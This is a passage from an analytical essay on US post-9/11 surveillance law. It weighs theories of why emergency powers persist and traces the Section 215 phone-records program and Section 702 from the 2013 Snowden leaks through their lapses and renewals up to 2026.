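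In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule reject the idea that emergency powers generally ratchet upward. American governments have jailed critics, suspended habeas corpus and interned citizens in wartime, and those measures ended. If every emergency had left some powers in place, they argue, Americans should have far fewer civil liberties now than a century ago, yet they have more. They also doubt that anyone has identified a mechanism that would let powers grow but not shrink. In his 2008 article, Vermeule writes that emergencies dissipate as uncertainty diminishes and emotions decay. If that is also true of the powers, they should recede after 2013 with or without a scandal, as long as no large attack renews the fear.

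The legal scholar Oren Gross is concerned more with what people come to regard as normal than with how much power the government holds. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), he argues that emergency law rarely stays separate from ordinary law. Northern Ireland's Special Powers Act of 1922 was meant to last a year, but its parliament made it permanent in 1933. Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act of 1974 survived in successive versions until a permanent law replaced it in 2000. Once a measure is familiar, legislators judge the next proposal against it and forget the earlier rules. On Gross's argument, reform after 2013 would adjust the powers but leave them in ordinary law, where officials would find other uses for them.

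The record up to 2012 partly supports each explanation. Congress made fourteen sections permanent, which fits both Higgs and Gross. So does the 2011 debate, in which members of Congress argued about how long to extend the 2001 law and hardly mentioned the 1978 law. The share of senators in favor fell, which suggests that fear was wearing off, as Posner and Vermeule would expect. But none of the temporary powers had ended ten years after the attacks, although Posner and Vermeule could fairly answer that the plots of 2009 and 2010 were real and that ten years was too soon to judge.

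### Blame

A fourth account looks at the choice facing a single legislator. If a power lapses and an attack follows, opponents will blame those who let it lapse, even if the power would not have prevented the attack. If the legislator renews it, the price is usually some criticism from civil liberties groups. So a legislator votes to renew if

chance of an attack × blame for it > political cost of renewing.

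The relevant blame is the extra blame for letting the power lapse. Whether the power works affects the formula only to the extent that voters know and care about it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a senator thinks there is a 5 percent chance of a serious attack before the next vote. She would lose 100 points of political support if she were blamed for the attack, and 2 points for renewing the power. Her expected loss from blame is 0.05 × 100 = 5 points, which is more than 2, so she renews. Then a newspaper reveals that the government has used the power on millions of ordinary people, and the loss from renewing rises to 8 points. That is more than 5, so she votes no, even though the danger of an attack and her opinion of the program haven't changed. If the bill's sponsors then add safeguards that reduce the loss from renewing to 4 points, she votes yes again.

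A disclosure can change the result by changing a small number of votes. Suppose all 100 senators expect blame of 5, and their costs of renewing are spread evenly from 0 to 8. About 62 will vote to renew, just over the 60 needed to end debate. If a disclosure adds 1 to every senator's cost, only about 50 will vote to renew, and the bill will fail.

The winter of 2005 to 2006 largely fits this account. After a disclosure and a failed vote, Congress added a few safeguards and renewed the law by a large majority. The account also explains the short extensions, which the formula leaves out. A senator who votes for five more weeks avoids blame for a lapse without endorsing the law, which appeals to both sides. But the program revealed in December 2005 did not depend on the PATRIOT Act and had no expiration date, so senators used the act's deadline to respond to it.

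One reason to doubt this account is Vermeule's point that senators share the blame among a hundred, while a president takes most of it. If our senator's share is 20 points instead of 100, her expected blame is 1, and she votes against renewal even before the disclosure. Lapses should then be common. Perhaps they were rare because party leaders and committee chairs, who cannot avoid blame so easily, decide what comes to a vote. The one clear lapse of the period came in February 2008, when House Democrats let the Protect America Act expire during the dispute over immunity for telephone companies. Unusually, they could point out that surveillance already approved would continue for up to a year, so there was much less to blame them for.

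| Account | Expected after 2013 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ratchet (Higgs) | Partial rollback, with powers remaining well above their level before the attacks | A return to the rules of September 10, 2001 |
| Fading fear (Posner and Vermeule) | Powers recede in quiet years, with or without a scandal | Powers that survive a long calm intact |
| Normalization (Gross) | Reforms adjust the powers, which stay in ordinary law and spread to other uses | Congress ending powers because the emergency is over |
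| Blame | Renewal by default; change mainly where a disclosure raises the cost | Lapses of active powers that nobody had criticized |

### What one country's record can test

These explanations are compatible. Fear affects the blame calculation through the estimated chance of an attack, and blame could be the mechanism that drives the ratchet. Higgs's theory is also hard to refute, because almost any outcome short of full repeal counts as a partial rollback. Strictly, testing it requires a comparison with the government that would have existed without the crisis, which nobody can observe. American surveillance might have grown after 2001 even without the attacks, since people were doing more on phones and computers that kept records of their activity.

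Causes are also hard to separate in the history of a single country. Fear of terrorism was falling when the 2013 disclosures came out, so if Congress then cut back a power, the timing alone cannot show whether the decline in fear or the disclosures led it to do so. No major attack followed the lapse of a power in these years, so it remains unknown whether legislators would have been blamed for one, as they feared.

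Temporary emergency powers do not always persist. Britain's 28-day limit on holding terrorism suspects needed regular renewal, and in January 2011 a new government let it drop back to 14 days. One case cannot show how often such powers persist, which would require comparing many countries and emergencies.

Comparing different powers within the United States is a little more informative, because they all faced the same public mood but differed in whether they had end dates and whether they were secret. The comparison is imperfect because Congress tended to put end dates on the powers it already distrusted, which would have faced more opposition anyway. The votes on Section 215 before 2013 are also almost no evidence about the phone records program, because most of the legislators voting, and nearly all of their constituents, did not know it existed.

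## The 2013 disclosures and the partial rollback of 2015

On June 5, 2013, The Guardian published a secret FISA court order that required Verizon Business Network Services, a telephone company, to give the NSA records of all its customers' calls, including local ones, "on an ongoing daily basis". Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had copied the order along with many other classified documents and given them to journalists. The order revealed what Senator Ron Wyden had hinted at in 2011. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, had answered "No, sir" at an open hearing in March 2013 when Wyden asked him whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans.

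Over the following days, more articles described how the NSA obtained foreigners' messages from American internet companies under Section 702. The government confirmed both programs and began to declassify court rulings about them. The phone records program had been secret, but Congress had debated Section 702 openly in 2008, so its outline was already public, though not its scale.

### Who could sue

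A federal court will hear a case only if the disputed action has harmed the person suing or is certain to harm them soon, a requirement called standing. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 for lack of standing. Amnesty International and the other plaintiffs often spoke with people abroad, but they could not prove that the government had intercepted their communications, and the Court called their fears a "speculative chain of possibilities".

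The leaked order solved this problem for Verizon's business customers, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which sued on June 11. The government replied that the ACLU had suffered no injury unless an analyst had looked at its records. In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit rejected this argument because the ACLU objected to the collection itself, which the government's own order proved. The judges added that every query made the NSA's computers search all the stored records, including the ACLU's.

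The government also argued that Congress had meant only the telephone companies to challenge these orders. But the companies had little reason to do so, since the law protected them from liability and they did not want to antagonize the government. The judges thought Congress had assumed customers would never find out about the orders, rather than deciding to bar them from suing.

Whether plaintiffs could challenge the surveillance in court depended on what the leak revealed. An appeals court in Washington later overturned a ruling against the phone records program because the plaintiffs used Verizon's wireless company, which the published order did not name. The documents were less useful for challenging the Section 702 program. It collects the messages of chosen targets, so a plaintiff still had to show that one of his foreign contacts was a target.

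### The first votes and rulings

The first test in Congress came seven weeks after the leak, when the House voted on an amendment to the annual defense spending bill proposed by Justin Amash, a Michigan Republican. The amendment would have barred the NSA from using Section 215 to collect the records of people who were not under investigation. The White House and the leaders of both parties in the House opposed it, and it failed on July 24 by 205 votes to 217. Democrats favored it by 111 to 83, and Republicans opposed it by 134 to 94. It would have passed the House if seven opponents had switched sides, but it would still have needed to pass the Senate.

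That December two federal judges disagreed about whether the program violated the Fourth Amendment. In *Klayman v. Obama*, Judge Richard Leon found that it probably did. He thought a five-year database of everyone's calls had little in common with the pen register that police had placed on one robber's line in *Smith v. Maryland*. Eleven days later, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *ACLU v. Clapper*, Judge William Pauley in New York held that the program was constitutional under *Smith v. Maryland* and dismissed the ACLU's case.

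Pauley (2013), in *American Civil Liberties Union v. Clapper*, opened by recounting that before September 11 the NSA had intercepted seven calls from the hijacker Khalid al-Mihdhar to an al Qaeda safe house in Yemen, without learning that he was calling from San Diego. Officials often argued that bulk phone records would have revealed his location, and this became the best-known argument for collecting everyone's records. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's January 2014 report concluded that bulk collection was unnecessary in this case, because the NSA already knew the safe house's number and the government could have asked American telephone companies for calls to and from that number alone.

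President Obama had meanwhile appointed a Review Group of five outsiders, among them a former acting director of the CIA. It reported in December 2013 that the phone records had not been essential to preventing attacks, and recommended that the telephone companies or another private body hold them instead of the government. The NSA kept the database, but in January 2014 Obama limited searches to two hops from the starting number instead of three and required a FISA judge to approve each starting number.

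### Did the phone records stop attacks?

Two weeks after the leak, Obama said in Berlin that the surveillance had averted "at least 50 threats". In July, Mike Rogers, who chaired the House intelligence committee, told the House that NSA programs had stopped terrorist attacks 54 times. The Congressional Research Service's *NSA Surveillance Leaks* pointed out that such statements did not always distinguish between the two programs.

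The number of cases credited to the phone records fell when senators questioned it. Patrick Leahy, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, read the classified list of cases and said at a hearing in July that it supported the value of Section 702 but did not show even several plots that the phone records had helped to stop (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Strengthening Privacy Rights and National Security*). The NSA's deputy director, John Inglis, replied that the phone records had contributed in 12 cases and that the figure of 54 covered both programs (Associated Press, 2013).

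The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Continued Oversight of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* (2018) records another hearing in October, at which Leahy pressed the NSA's director, General Keith Alexander. Alexander agreed that the 54 cases were not all plots and that only 13 had any link to the United States. Leahy then recalled that Inglis had named only one case in which the government needed the phone records to stop terrorist activity, and Alexander replied that he thought there might be two.

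The oversight board studied the 12 cases using classified files and briefings. It asked what the phone records had contributed to each case and whether investigators could have learned the same thing by requesting particular people's records. A case could fall into more than one category.

| What the phone records did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
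| Suggested that a foreign suspect or plot had no US contacts | 5 |
| Helped the FBI set priorities in an urgent investigation | 4 |
| Arguably identified an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the country | 0 |
| Uncovered a plot | 0 |
| Disrupted a plot | 0 |

Officials had often cited the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The NSA discovered it by intercepting emails in which Najibullah Zazi asked an al Qaeda courier in Pakistan how to mix explosives. The FBI then identified Zazi with a national security letter. The bulk phone records later supplied a previously unknown number for one of his accomplices, Adis Medunjanin, whom the FBI already suspected. The FBI did not arrest Medunjanin until January 2010, four months after the plot's discovery, so the speed of the NSA's database made no difference.

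The one unknown suspect was Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego cabdriver who had sent $8,500 to al-Shabaab, a Somali group allied with al Qaeda, but had not planned an attack. In 2007 the NSA found an indirect link between his number and one it was tracking in Somalia. The FBI had investigated Moalin before and closed the case, and his number had already come up in other open investigations, so agents might have found him anyway.

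The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had changed the outcome of an investigation. This finding is more significant because the government had chosen the 12 cases as its successes, so the sample favored the program. The board recommended ending the program, though its two Republican members dissented.

New America's *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?* used only public information. It examined the cases of 225 people recruited or inspired by al Qaeda or similar groups and charged in the United States since September 11, to find what had first prompted each investigation. Most began with informants, tips from communities or other traditional methods. The phone records had started at most 1.8 percent of them (four people), and Section 702 had played a role in 4.4 percent. The researchers could not identify the source for 28 percent.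 In Moalin's case, court documents show that the FBI waited two months after the NSA's tip before tapping his phone, which undercuts the argument that the government needed the database for speed.

Benjamin Wittes, a Brookings Institution scholar generally sympathetic to the NSA, called the study fatally flawed. In *A Critique of the New America Foundation's Recent NSA Report*, Wittes (2014) argued that American criminal cases are the wrong place to look for a foreign intelligence agency's achievements, because its best work may disrupt a plot abroad and never reach a court. He also objected that information can matter long after an investigation begins, and that 24 of the study's 105 incidents dated from before 2006, when the FISA court first approved the program.

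Wittes's criticism is persuasive about Section 702, which targets foreigners abroad. It is weaker against the phone records program, which was meant to find terrorists' contacts inside the United States. As he acknowledged, the NSA was also collecting phone records before 2006. The oversight board's review largely answers his point about later stages, because the board counted every use of the records and still found little benefit. Some of the cases of unknown origin may have begun with phone records, but the government had a strong incentive to publicize such successes, and its own list contained only 12.

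### Reassurance and insurance

Officials replied that foiled plots were the wrong measure, and at the October hearing Clapper proposed a "peace of mind metric" instead. After the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, the NSA had used the phone records to check whether the bombers were also planning an attack in New York. That summer, when several American diplomatic posts closed because of a threat from al Qaeda's Yemeni branch, the agency had checked each phone number or address that pointed to the United States and found no domestic plot.

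A search that finds nothing can help investigators in a hurry by showing them where not to look, but it is reassuring only if the database is nearly complete. In court the government disputed that it collected virtually all Americans' call records, and declined to explain what was missing. The board accepted that negative results had some value, but doubted that they justified collecting everyone's records to help in cases where there was no threat to the country.

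Some officials also compared the program to a burglar alarm or a fire insurance policy, which can be worth having even if there has been no burglary or fire yet. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, made a similar case at the October hearing. She recalled the CIA's warning in the summer of 2001 of a coming attack, and believed that the phone records, together with other programs, would give the country a chance to catch a future al-Mihdhar.

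The absence of past successes cannot refute this argument, because protection against a rare catastrophe may justify large sacrifices. But several attacks were attempted while the program was running, and it gave no advance warning of the subway plot, the bomb on the Christmas Day flight to Detroit in 2009 or the failed car bomb in Times Square in 2010. The NSA could also have kept most of the protection with less intrusion on privacy if the telephone companies had held the records and answered specific requests quickly. By 2014 Congress was largely debating that alternative.

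### The Second Circuit and the deadline

In May 2014 the House passed the USA FREEDOM Act, though some of its original supporters had abandoned it because they thought the final wording still allowed bulk collection. The Senate's stricter version won 58 votes in November, two short of the 60 it needed to proceed. Blocking the bill left the bulk collection program running, so the bill's opponents did not have to win a vote for the program itself.

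On May 7, 2015, less than four weeks before Section 215 was due to expire, a three-judge panel of the Second Circuit ruled unanimously that the section had never authorized the program. Section 215 covered records "relevant to an authorized investigation", and the government compared this to a grand jury's broad power to demand evidence. It cited a case in which a court had upheld a subpoena for records of every money order above $1,000 that Western Union's main agent in Kansas City had handled over more than two years.

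The judges answered that the government's idea of relevance was "unprecedented and unwarranted". They said that even the broadest subpoenas concerned particular facts or a limited period, whereas the phone orders covered everyone indefinitely, including calls that nobody had made yet. The government had not named a specific investigation to which all these records were relevant, and in effect it treated all counterterrorism as one investigation. Congress had also excluded "threat assessments", the FBI's preliminary inquiries, from Section 215, and the phone records program had even less connection to a particular suspect than those.

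The oversight board had reached the same conclusion, and it also objected that the NSA was receiving records that Section 215 allowed only the FBI to obtain. It rejected the argument that Congress had approved the program by renewing the section in 2010 and 2011. Like Wyden in 2011, it objected that a secret interpretation kept voters from knowing what the law was.

The Second Circuit did not decide whether the program was constitutional, and it did not order the NSA to stop, because Congress was about to vote. Mitch McConnell, the Republican majority leader of the Senate, wanted to extend Section 215 without changes, one of the options described in the Congressional Research Service's *The Potential Impact of the Second Circuit's Ruling Against Bulk Collection*. But under the court's reading of the statute, an unchanged Section 215 would still not authorize bulk collection.

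The House passed a new version of the USA FREEDOM Act on May 13 by 338 votes to 88. On May 23 the bill fell three votes short of the 60 it needed in the Senate, which also rejected a two-month extension of the existing law. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, then blocked even shorter extensions. On June 1 the business records power, the roving wiretap power and the unused lone wolf provision lapsed. According to the ACLU, this was the first time Section 215 had expired since 2001. On June 2 the Senate passed the House bill by 67 to 32, and Obama signed it that evening.

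### What the USA FREEDOM Act changed

The Act left the records with the telephone companies. To obtain them, the government had to give the FISA court a "specific selection term". For daily access to call records, this term had to identify an individual, an account or a personal device. The government also had to show a reasonable suspicion that the term was linked to international terrorism. If the court agreed, the companies supplied the records of numbers within two hops. For other business records the term could be broader, but it could not simply be a telephone company, a city or an area code. Congress applied similar limits to FISA pen registers and national security letters so that the government could not move bulk collection to another law, as it had in 2004 and 2006.

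The oversight board assumed that each number has 75 contacts not already in the chain. On that assumption, three hops from one starting number reach 75 + 5,625 + 421,875 = 427,575 numbers and two hops reach 5,700, so removing the third hop cuts the total by a factor of about 75. The NSA searched from about 300 starting numbers in 2012. If their chains never overlapped, three hops would reach 128 million numbers and two would reach 1.7 million.

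Obama had already made this cut in February 2014, but another president could have reversed it until the Act made it law. The NSA, which under the old program had also held the records that no search reached, now received only the search results. Two hops can still cover a great many people, and the later program averaged more than a million phone numbers per order.

The NSA lost access to some older records. It had kept records for five years, while federal rules required telephone companies to keep them for only 18 months, and Congress did not lengthen that period. The board had found no case in which the older records mattered.

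The Act also changed the FISA court. Former judges had told the oversight board that they were comfortable hearing only the government on individual wiretaps, but would have liked to hear opposing arguments about whole programs. The court now had to choose at least five outside advocates and appoint one when a case raised a new or significant question of law, unless it found this inappropriate. The government had to publish the court's significant opinions with secret details removed, or at least summaries of them. Wyden and Mark Udall had proposed a similar publication requirement in 2011.

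Curley, in *Restraining US Government Emergency Powers*, doubted that relying on the FISA court would achieve much, since it had refused only about a dozen of roughly 34,000 requests. That is a fair warning about judicial approval, but the 2015 limit did not depend on skeptical judges. It barred orders for all of a company's customers, so even a judge who approved every lawful request could no longer approve one.

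The NSA had 180 days to make the change, and it resumed bulk collection in the meantime with the FISA court's permission. In October the Second Circuit declined to stop the collection. The bulk program ended in late November 2015, more than six months after the ruling that it was illegal.

### What the Act left alone

Section 702 continued almost unchanged, and officials could still search the collected messages for an American's name without a warrant. The program continued partly because the evidence for it was better. In July 2014 the oversight board judged the core of Section 702 lawful and valuable, but recommended new limits on searches for Americans.

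Congress also did not change surveillance under Executive Order 12333, a 1981 order that governs most intelligence collection abroad. Alexander told senators that the NSA did most of its collection under this order alone. Procedures approved in 2009 let analysts trace chains of contacts through Americans' numbers and email addresses in that data. Alexander told Leahy that the executive branch reviewed this work and the FISA court did not, and that he believed congressional committees had received reports. Delayed-notice searches, the looser purpose test for FISA wiretaps and the FBI's power to issue national security letters without a judge's approval also remained. Congress extended the three expiring powers, including the rest of Section 215, to December 2019.

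Experts still disagree about how much the reform achieved. For *Expert Views on Privacy and Civil Liberties 25 Years After September 11*, Laperruque (2026) asked nine specialists to name the biggest correction to post-9/11 policies. Three named the USA FREEDOM Act, one of them together with the end of Section 215. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center said there had been no correction and that the reforms were modest compared with the growth in what the government could do. The Act ended the largest known collection of Americans' phone records, but that program was a small part of the NSA's work.

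### The leak, the courts and the expiry date

Without Snowden, the 2015 rollback would probably not have happened when it did. The program had run under Section 215 for seven years, and the FISA court and Congress had repeatedly renewed the authority for it. The leak gave the ACLU standing, and within a week of the first article 13 senators had asked the oversight board to investigate. But the law took two years to pass, and in that time the Amash amendment failed and 58 senators fell short of the 60 votes needed to advance a reform bill.

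The courts had a smaller role. The lower courts had split, and a House committee had approved the reform bill a week before the Second Circuit ruled. The ruling mattered mainly because senators who wanted to keep the program could no longer rely on a simple extension.

In November 2014, opponents of reform kept the program by blocking the bill. Because of the expiry date, blocking it in June 2015 meant losing the program along with the roving wiretaps and business records powers, so some senators who preferred the old program accepted the new one. The two votes are not directly comparable because the Senate had gained a Republican majority between them, but the new majority leader had opposed the bill.

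Fading fear explains the timing less well. The Islamic State had seized large parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014, and opponents of the bill had cited the group as a reason to keep the program. The blame account explains it better, because the leak had made renewal politically risky, and the new system let legislators limit the program without appearing to give up phone records altogether.

Section 702 is a rough comparison, since the same leak exposed it in the same week. In June 2014 the House voted 293 to 123 to stop funding warrantless searches for Americans' information in data collected under Section 702. The measure received 88 more votes than the Amash amendment had, but congressional negotiators dropped it from the final spending law. Section 702 was not due to expire until the end of 2017, so its supporters could wait without losing the authority.

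## What ended and what survived, 2015 to 2026

In 2015, Congress created a phone records program that left the records with the telephone companies. It ran for a little over three years before the NSA itself shut it down.

### The replacement phone records program

The NSA received about 151 million call records in 2016, 534 million in 2017 and 434 million in 2018. These totals include duplicates, because two companies can record the same call. The average court order produced nearly 4 million records in 2016 and about 31 million in 2018.

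On June 28, 2018, the NSA announced that it was deleting all the call records it had received under the program since 2015. Its analysts had noticed that companies were sending some records the agency had no authority to receive, and it could not separate these from the rest. The two-hop method spread the errors. If a company wrongly listed a number among a suspect's contacts, the NSA then requested that number's calls too, and so received the records of people with no connection to the suspect. The NSA received more faulty records that October and suspended the program early in 2019. The public found out in March, when a congressional aide mentioned the suspension on a podcast.

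In August 2019 Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, confirmed the shutdown but asked Congress to make the authority permanent, in case the program became useful again. The House Judiciary Committee had defended the unused lone wolf power on similar grounds in 2011. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported in February 2020 that the program had cost about $100 million over four years and produced 15 intelligence reports. Only two gave the FBI new information, which works out to about $50 million each. One led agents to check a person and take no further action, and the other led them to open a foreign intelligence investigation. The board did not disclose how the investigation turned out, so the program may have been worth more than it appears, but it was a poor return on a power that Congress had fought over for two years.

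The NSA had dropped another program before anyone outside the government knew about it. In December 2011 it stopped collecting internet metadata in bulk under the FISA court's pen register order, after Ron Wyden and Mark Udall pressed officials for evidence that it worked. The agency also had other kinds of collection that could meet some of the same needs, according to an internal NSA document that The New York Times later obtained through a lawsuit. It therefore gave up less than the program's end suggests.

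### The lapse of Section 215

Section 215, roving wiretaps and the lone wolf power were due to expire on December 15, 2019. Congress extended them for three months in a stopgap spending law. On March 11, 2020, the House voted 278 to 136 to renew all three and abolish the phone records program, but the Senate did not take up the bill in time, and the powers lapsed on March 15.

In May the Senate passed its own version by 80 to 16, after voting 77 to 19 for an amendment to strengthen the role of outside advocates in the FISA court. Another amendment would have barred the government from using Section 215 to obtain Americans' web browsing and search records. It won 59 votes, one fewer than it needed.

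By then many Republicans distrusted FISA because the Justice Department's inspector general had found, in December 2019, 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. Trump threatened to veto the bill. The Justice Department also opposed the bill because it thought the Senate's safeguards went too far. House leaders withdrew it, and Congress never renewed the three powers.

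The law on business records therefore returned to the 1998 wording that was in force on September 10, 2001. That wording covers only four kinds of business and requires specific facts about the person in the records. But the FBI may still use the 2001 version in investigations it opened before the lapse, and national security letters and grand jury subpoenas cover many of the same records. The Justice Department preferred a lapse to the Senate's safeguards, which suggests it did not expect to lose much.

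In September 2020, almost five years after the bulk program ended, an appeals court ruled on it in *United States v. Moalin*. Officials had presented the case of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego cabdriver, as the program's main success. The court held that the collection had violated FISA and might well have violated the Fourth Amendment, but it upheld Moalin's conviction because it found that the phone records had not tainted the evidence against him. The judges added that the classified record contradicted any contrary impression that officials' public statements had created.

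### Section 702 from 2018 to 2024

Section 702 grew during the same years. The official estimate of its targets rose from about 94,000 in 2015 to 349,823 in 2025.

Congress renewed Section 702 in January 2018, by 256 to 164 in the House and 65 to 34 in the Senate, and extended it to the end of 2023. It also required the FBI to get a court order before reading the results of a search for an American, but only when the FBI already had an open criminal investigation unrelated to national security. By the end of 2022 the FBI had never obtained such an order.

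In May 2023 the government released a FISA court opinion that found FBI staff had improperly searched the data for 133 people arrested during the 2020 protests and for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. When the oversight board reported on the program that September, all five members considered it valuable and wanted Congress to renew it. Officials credited the program with helping to find Ayman al-Zawahiri, the al Qaeda leader whom an American drone killed in Kabul in 2022. But the board's three Democrats wrote that the FBI had offered little to justify the nearly five million searches for Americans it had run from 2019 to 2022. They recommended that a judge approve access to the results, but the two Republicans disagreed.

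The evidence is therefore stronger for the collection than for the searches. The government often points out that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702, a figure repeated in Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). The figure shows how much officials use the program, but not how much of the information they could have obtained another way or how much came from searching for Americans.

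With the deadline near, Congress put a four-month extension into the annual defense bill in December 2023. In April 2024 the House voted on an amendment by Andy Biggs, an Arizona Republican, that would have required a warrant, with some exceptions, to search the data for information about Americans. It failed on a tie, 212 to 212, with Republicans voting 128 to 86 in favor and Democrats 126 to 84 against. The House then passed the renewal 273 to 147, the Senate passed it 60 to 34, and President Biden signed it on April 20.

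The new law made 56 changes, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit* (2026). It wrote the FBI's internal approval rules for these searches into the statute and permanently barred the NSA from collecting messages that merely mentioned a target. In other respects it widened the program. Wiley Connect's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities* explains that officials could now search the data to vet foreigners who wanted to travel to the United States, and that the court's approved categories came to include international drug trafficking as well as terrorism, foreign governments and weapons proliferation.

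The law also expanded the kinds of company that must help with surveillance. Section 702's definition had covered telephone, email and similar services. In 2022 the FISA court ruled that one company, reportedly a data center, fell outside that definition. Congress responded by adding any service provider with access to equipment that people use, or might use, to transmit or store communications. It exempted homes, hotels, restaurants and community facilities. Supporters said they needed only a small fix and that more exact wording would reveal a secret. Critics said the new definition could cover an office landlord or a repair firm with access to a router. The Justice Department promised to use the definition narrowly, but that promise does not bind later administrations.

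Lawfare observed that the program's supporters had won most of what they wanted in 2024 but would soon have to ask Congress to renew it again. House leaders had shortened the renewal from five years to two to win over conservative Republicans.

### Searches for Americans

The FBI ran almost 3 million searches for information about Americans in 2021. The official fact sheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* gives the totals since then.

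| Year | FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The largest fall in the FBI's searches of Section 702 data came before Congress acted. In 2021 and 2022 the FBI changed its search system so that staff had to choose to include Section 702 data, and began requiring a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. The FISA court was criticizing the FBI at the time, and Section 702 was due to expire in 2023. The 2024 statute may explain part of the later drop, although the number of searches had already halved in 2023.

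The 2025 figure was 34 percent higher than the one for 2024. The FBI reported the increase to Congress in a letter of March 11, 2026, which did not explain it, according to The Record. The true number may be higher. In March 2026 a FISA court judge found serious problems with the filtering tools agencies use to pick out people who have communicated with targets (Baratta 2026, *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*). If an agent can find an American's messages with a filter, the official count of searches may miss it, and critics quoted by the Daily Herald called 7,413 a possible undercount. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA who supports the program, told the paper that the court's concern showed that oversight was working. The government had to publish the judge's opinion within 180 days, by September 13, but had not done so by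 September 24.

The drop in FBI searches weakens one objection to requiring a warrant. Intelligence officials say a warrant rule would slow urgent investigations and stop analysts from following hunches, according to Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). When the FBI ran millions of searches a year, judges could not have reviewed them all. At 7,413 a year, or about 20 a day, they could review many of them, especially if the rule applied only when a search found something. The objection about hunches remains, because an agent with only a hunch cannot show probable cause.

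Courts disagree about whether the Constitution already requires a warrant. A federal appeals court in New York suggested in 2019 that a search for an American could count as a separate search under the Fourth Amendment, and in December 2024 a trial judge in the same case ruled that it did. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* notes that the FISA court has rejected the argument.

### How Section 702 expired in 2026

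The two-year renewal expired in April 2026. The administration asked for another 18 months without changes. Congress could not agree on a longer renewal, so it extended the law by 13 days and then by 45, Fox News' *FISA showdown* (2026) reported. Between those extensions, the House passed a three-year renewal, but the Senate rejected it. The bill also banned the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital currency, and the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, had warned that this provision would make it "dead on arrival", according to Fox News' *Trump signs stopgap FISA extension after Senate blocks long-term renewal*.

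By early June negotiators seemed close to a three-year extension of Section 702 with moderate reforms and no warrant rule. Trump then named Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte was known for using his housing post to attack people the president regarded as enemies. Democrats who had long supported Section 702 refused to renew it while he was due to run the intelligence agencies. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, compared giving Pulte the power to search the collected data for Americans to putting a machine gun "in the hand of a 5-year-old".

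On June 11 the House voted on a short extension with no changes. House leaders used a procedure that required a two-thirds majority, or 278 of the 416 votes cast. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported that the bill got 198 votes, with 218 against. Seven Democrats voted for it and 19 Republicans voted against it. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, called it a show vote that Republican leaders knew they would lose. Attempts in the Senate also failed, and members left town.

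The whole part of FISA that Congress had added in 2008 was automatically repealed at the end of June 12. Congress had set the same expiry date for the new surveillance power and for the sections that required a court order before the government could target an American abroad, so the repeal ended both.

### Why collection continued after the repeal

Section 702's transition clause keeps any existing "order, authorization, or directive" in effect until it expires. The FISA court gave its latest yearly approval on March 17, 2026, according to the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026). Collection can therefore continue until March 17, 2027, about nine months after the repeal. Analysts can add new targets during that time because the court does not approve targets individually.

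Before the repeal, supporters warned that the program might stop at once. Himes said that relying on the court's approval had "never been tested in court". Rick Crawford, the Republican who chairs the House intelligence committee, feared that companies would lose their protection from lawsuits and stop cooperating. The Congressional Research Service gives good reason to doubt both claims. The clause expressly continues the companies' legal protection, and in 2008 the FISA court upheld a directive to Yahoo under a similar clause in the expired Protect America Act. Himes was right that no court had ruled on this version of the clause, but Congress had strengthened it since the Yahoo case. A company that refuses to comply also risks a fine of $250,000 a day. According to Demand Progress, a group that campaigns for a warrant rule, the Justice Department conceded in writing in April 2024 that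 collection could continue after a lapse.

Gerstell took a more moderate position, telling NPR that the lapse was not "a horrific risk" but that it was irresponsible to accept any avoidable risk. A company could still have stopped providing messages while the court reviewed its challenge, a review that can take 30 days.

The transition clause for Section 215 gives the government more latitude. It depends on when an investigation began, so it has no end date. Agents could use the lapsed power against a person who joined al Qaeda in 2026 if he fell within an investigation of the group that began in 2010.

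Without such clauses, agents would have to drop a wiretap in the middle of a case if Congress missed a deadline, and supporters of a power could use that prospect to demand renewal without reforms. The drawback is that the public can no longer tell from an expiry date when the surveillance will stop.

If Congress does nothing before March 17, 2027, the government will generally need an individual FISA order for each target whose messages it collects in the United States. With 349,823 targets and eleven judges, each judge would have to consider nearly 32,000 applications a year. Many applications would fail, since a foreigner can have useful information without being an agent of a foreign power. Collection fell sharply in 2007 because Judge Vinson insisted on individual findings.

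Some senators have looked for another legal basis. On June 6, 2026, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairmen of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio asking him to have the agencies identify what they would lose and, if necessary, draft an executive order to fill the gap. A president may order a good deal of collection abroad without Congress, but an order to collect from wires inside the United States would raise the same question Stellar Wind raised in 2001, because FISA is still written to be the exclusive means for surveillance there.

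### The attempt to renew it before January

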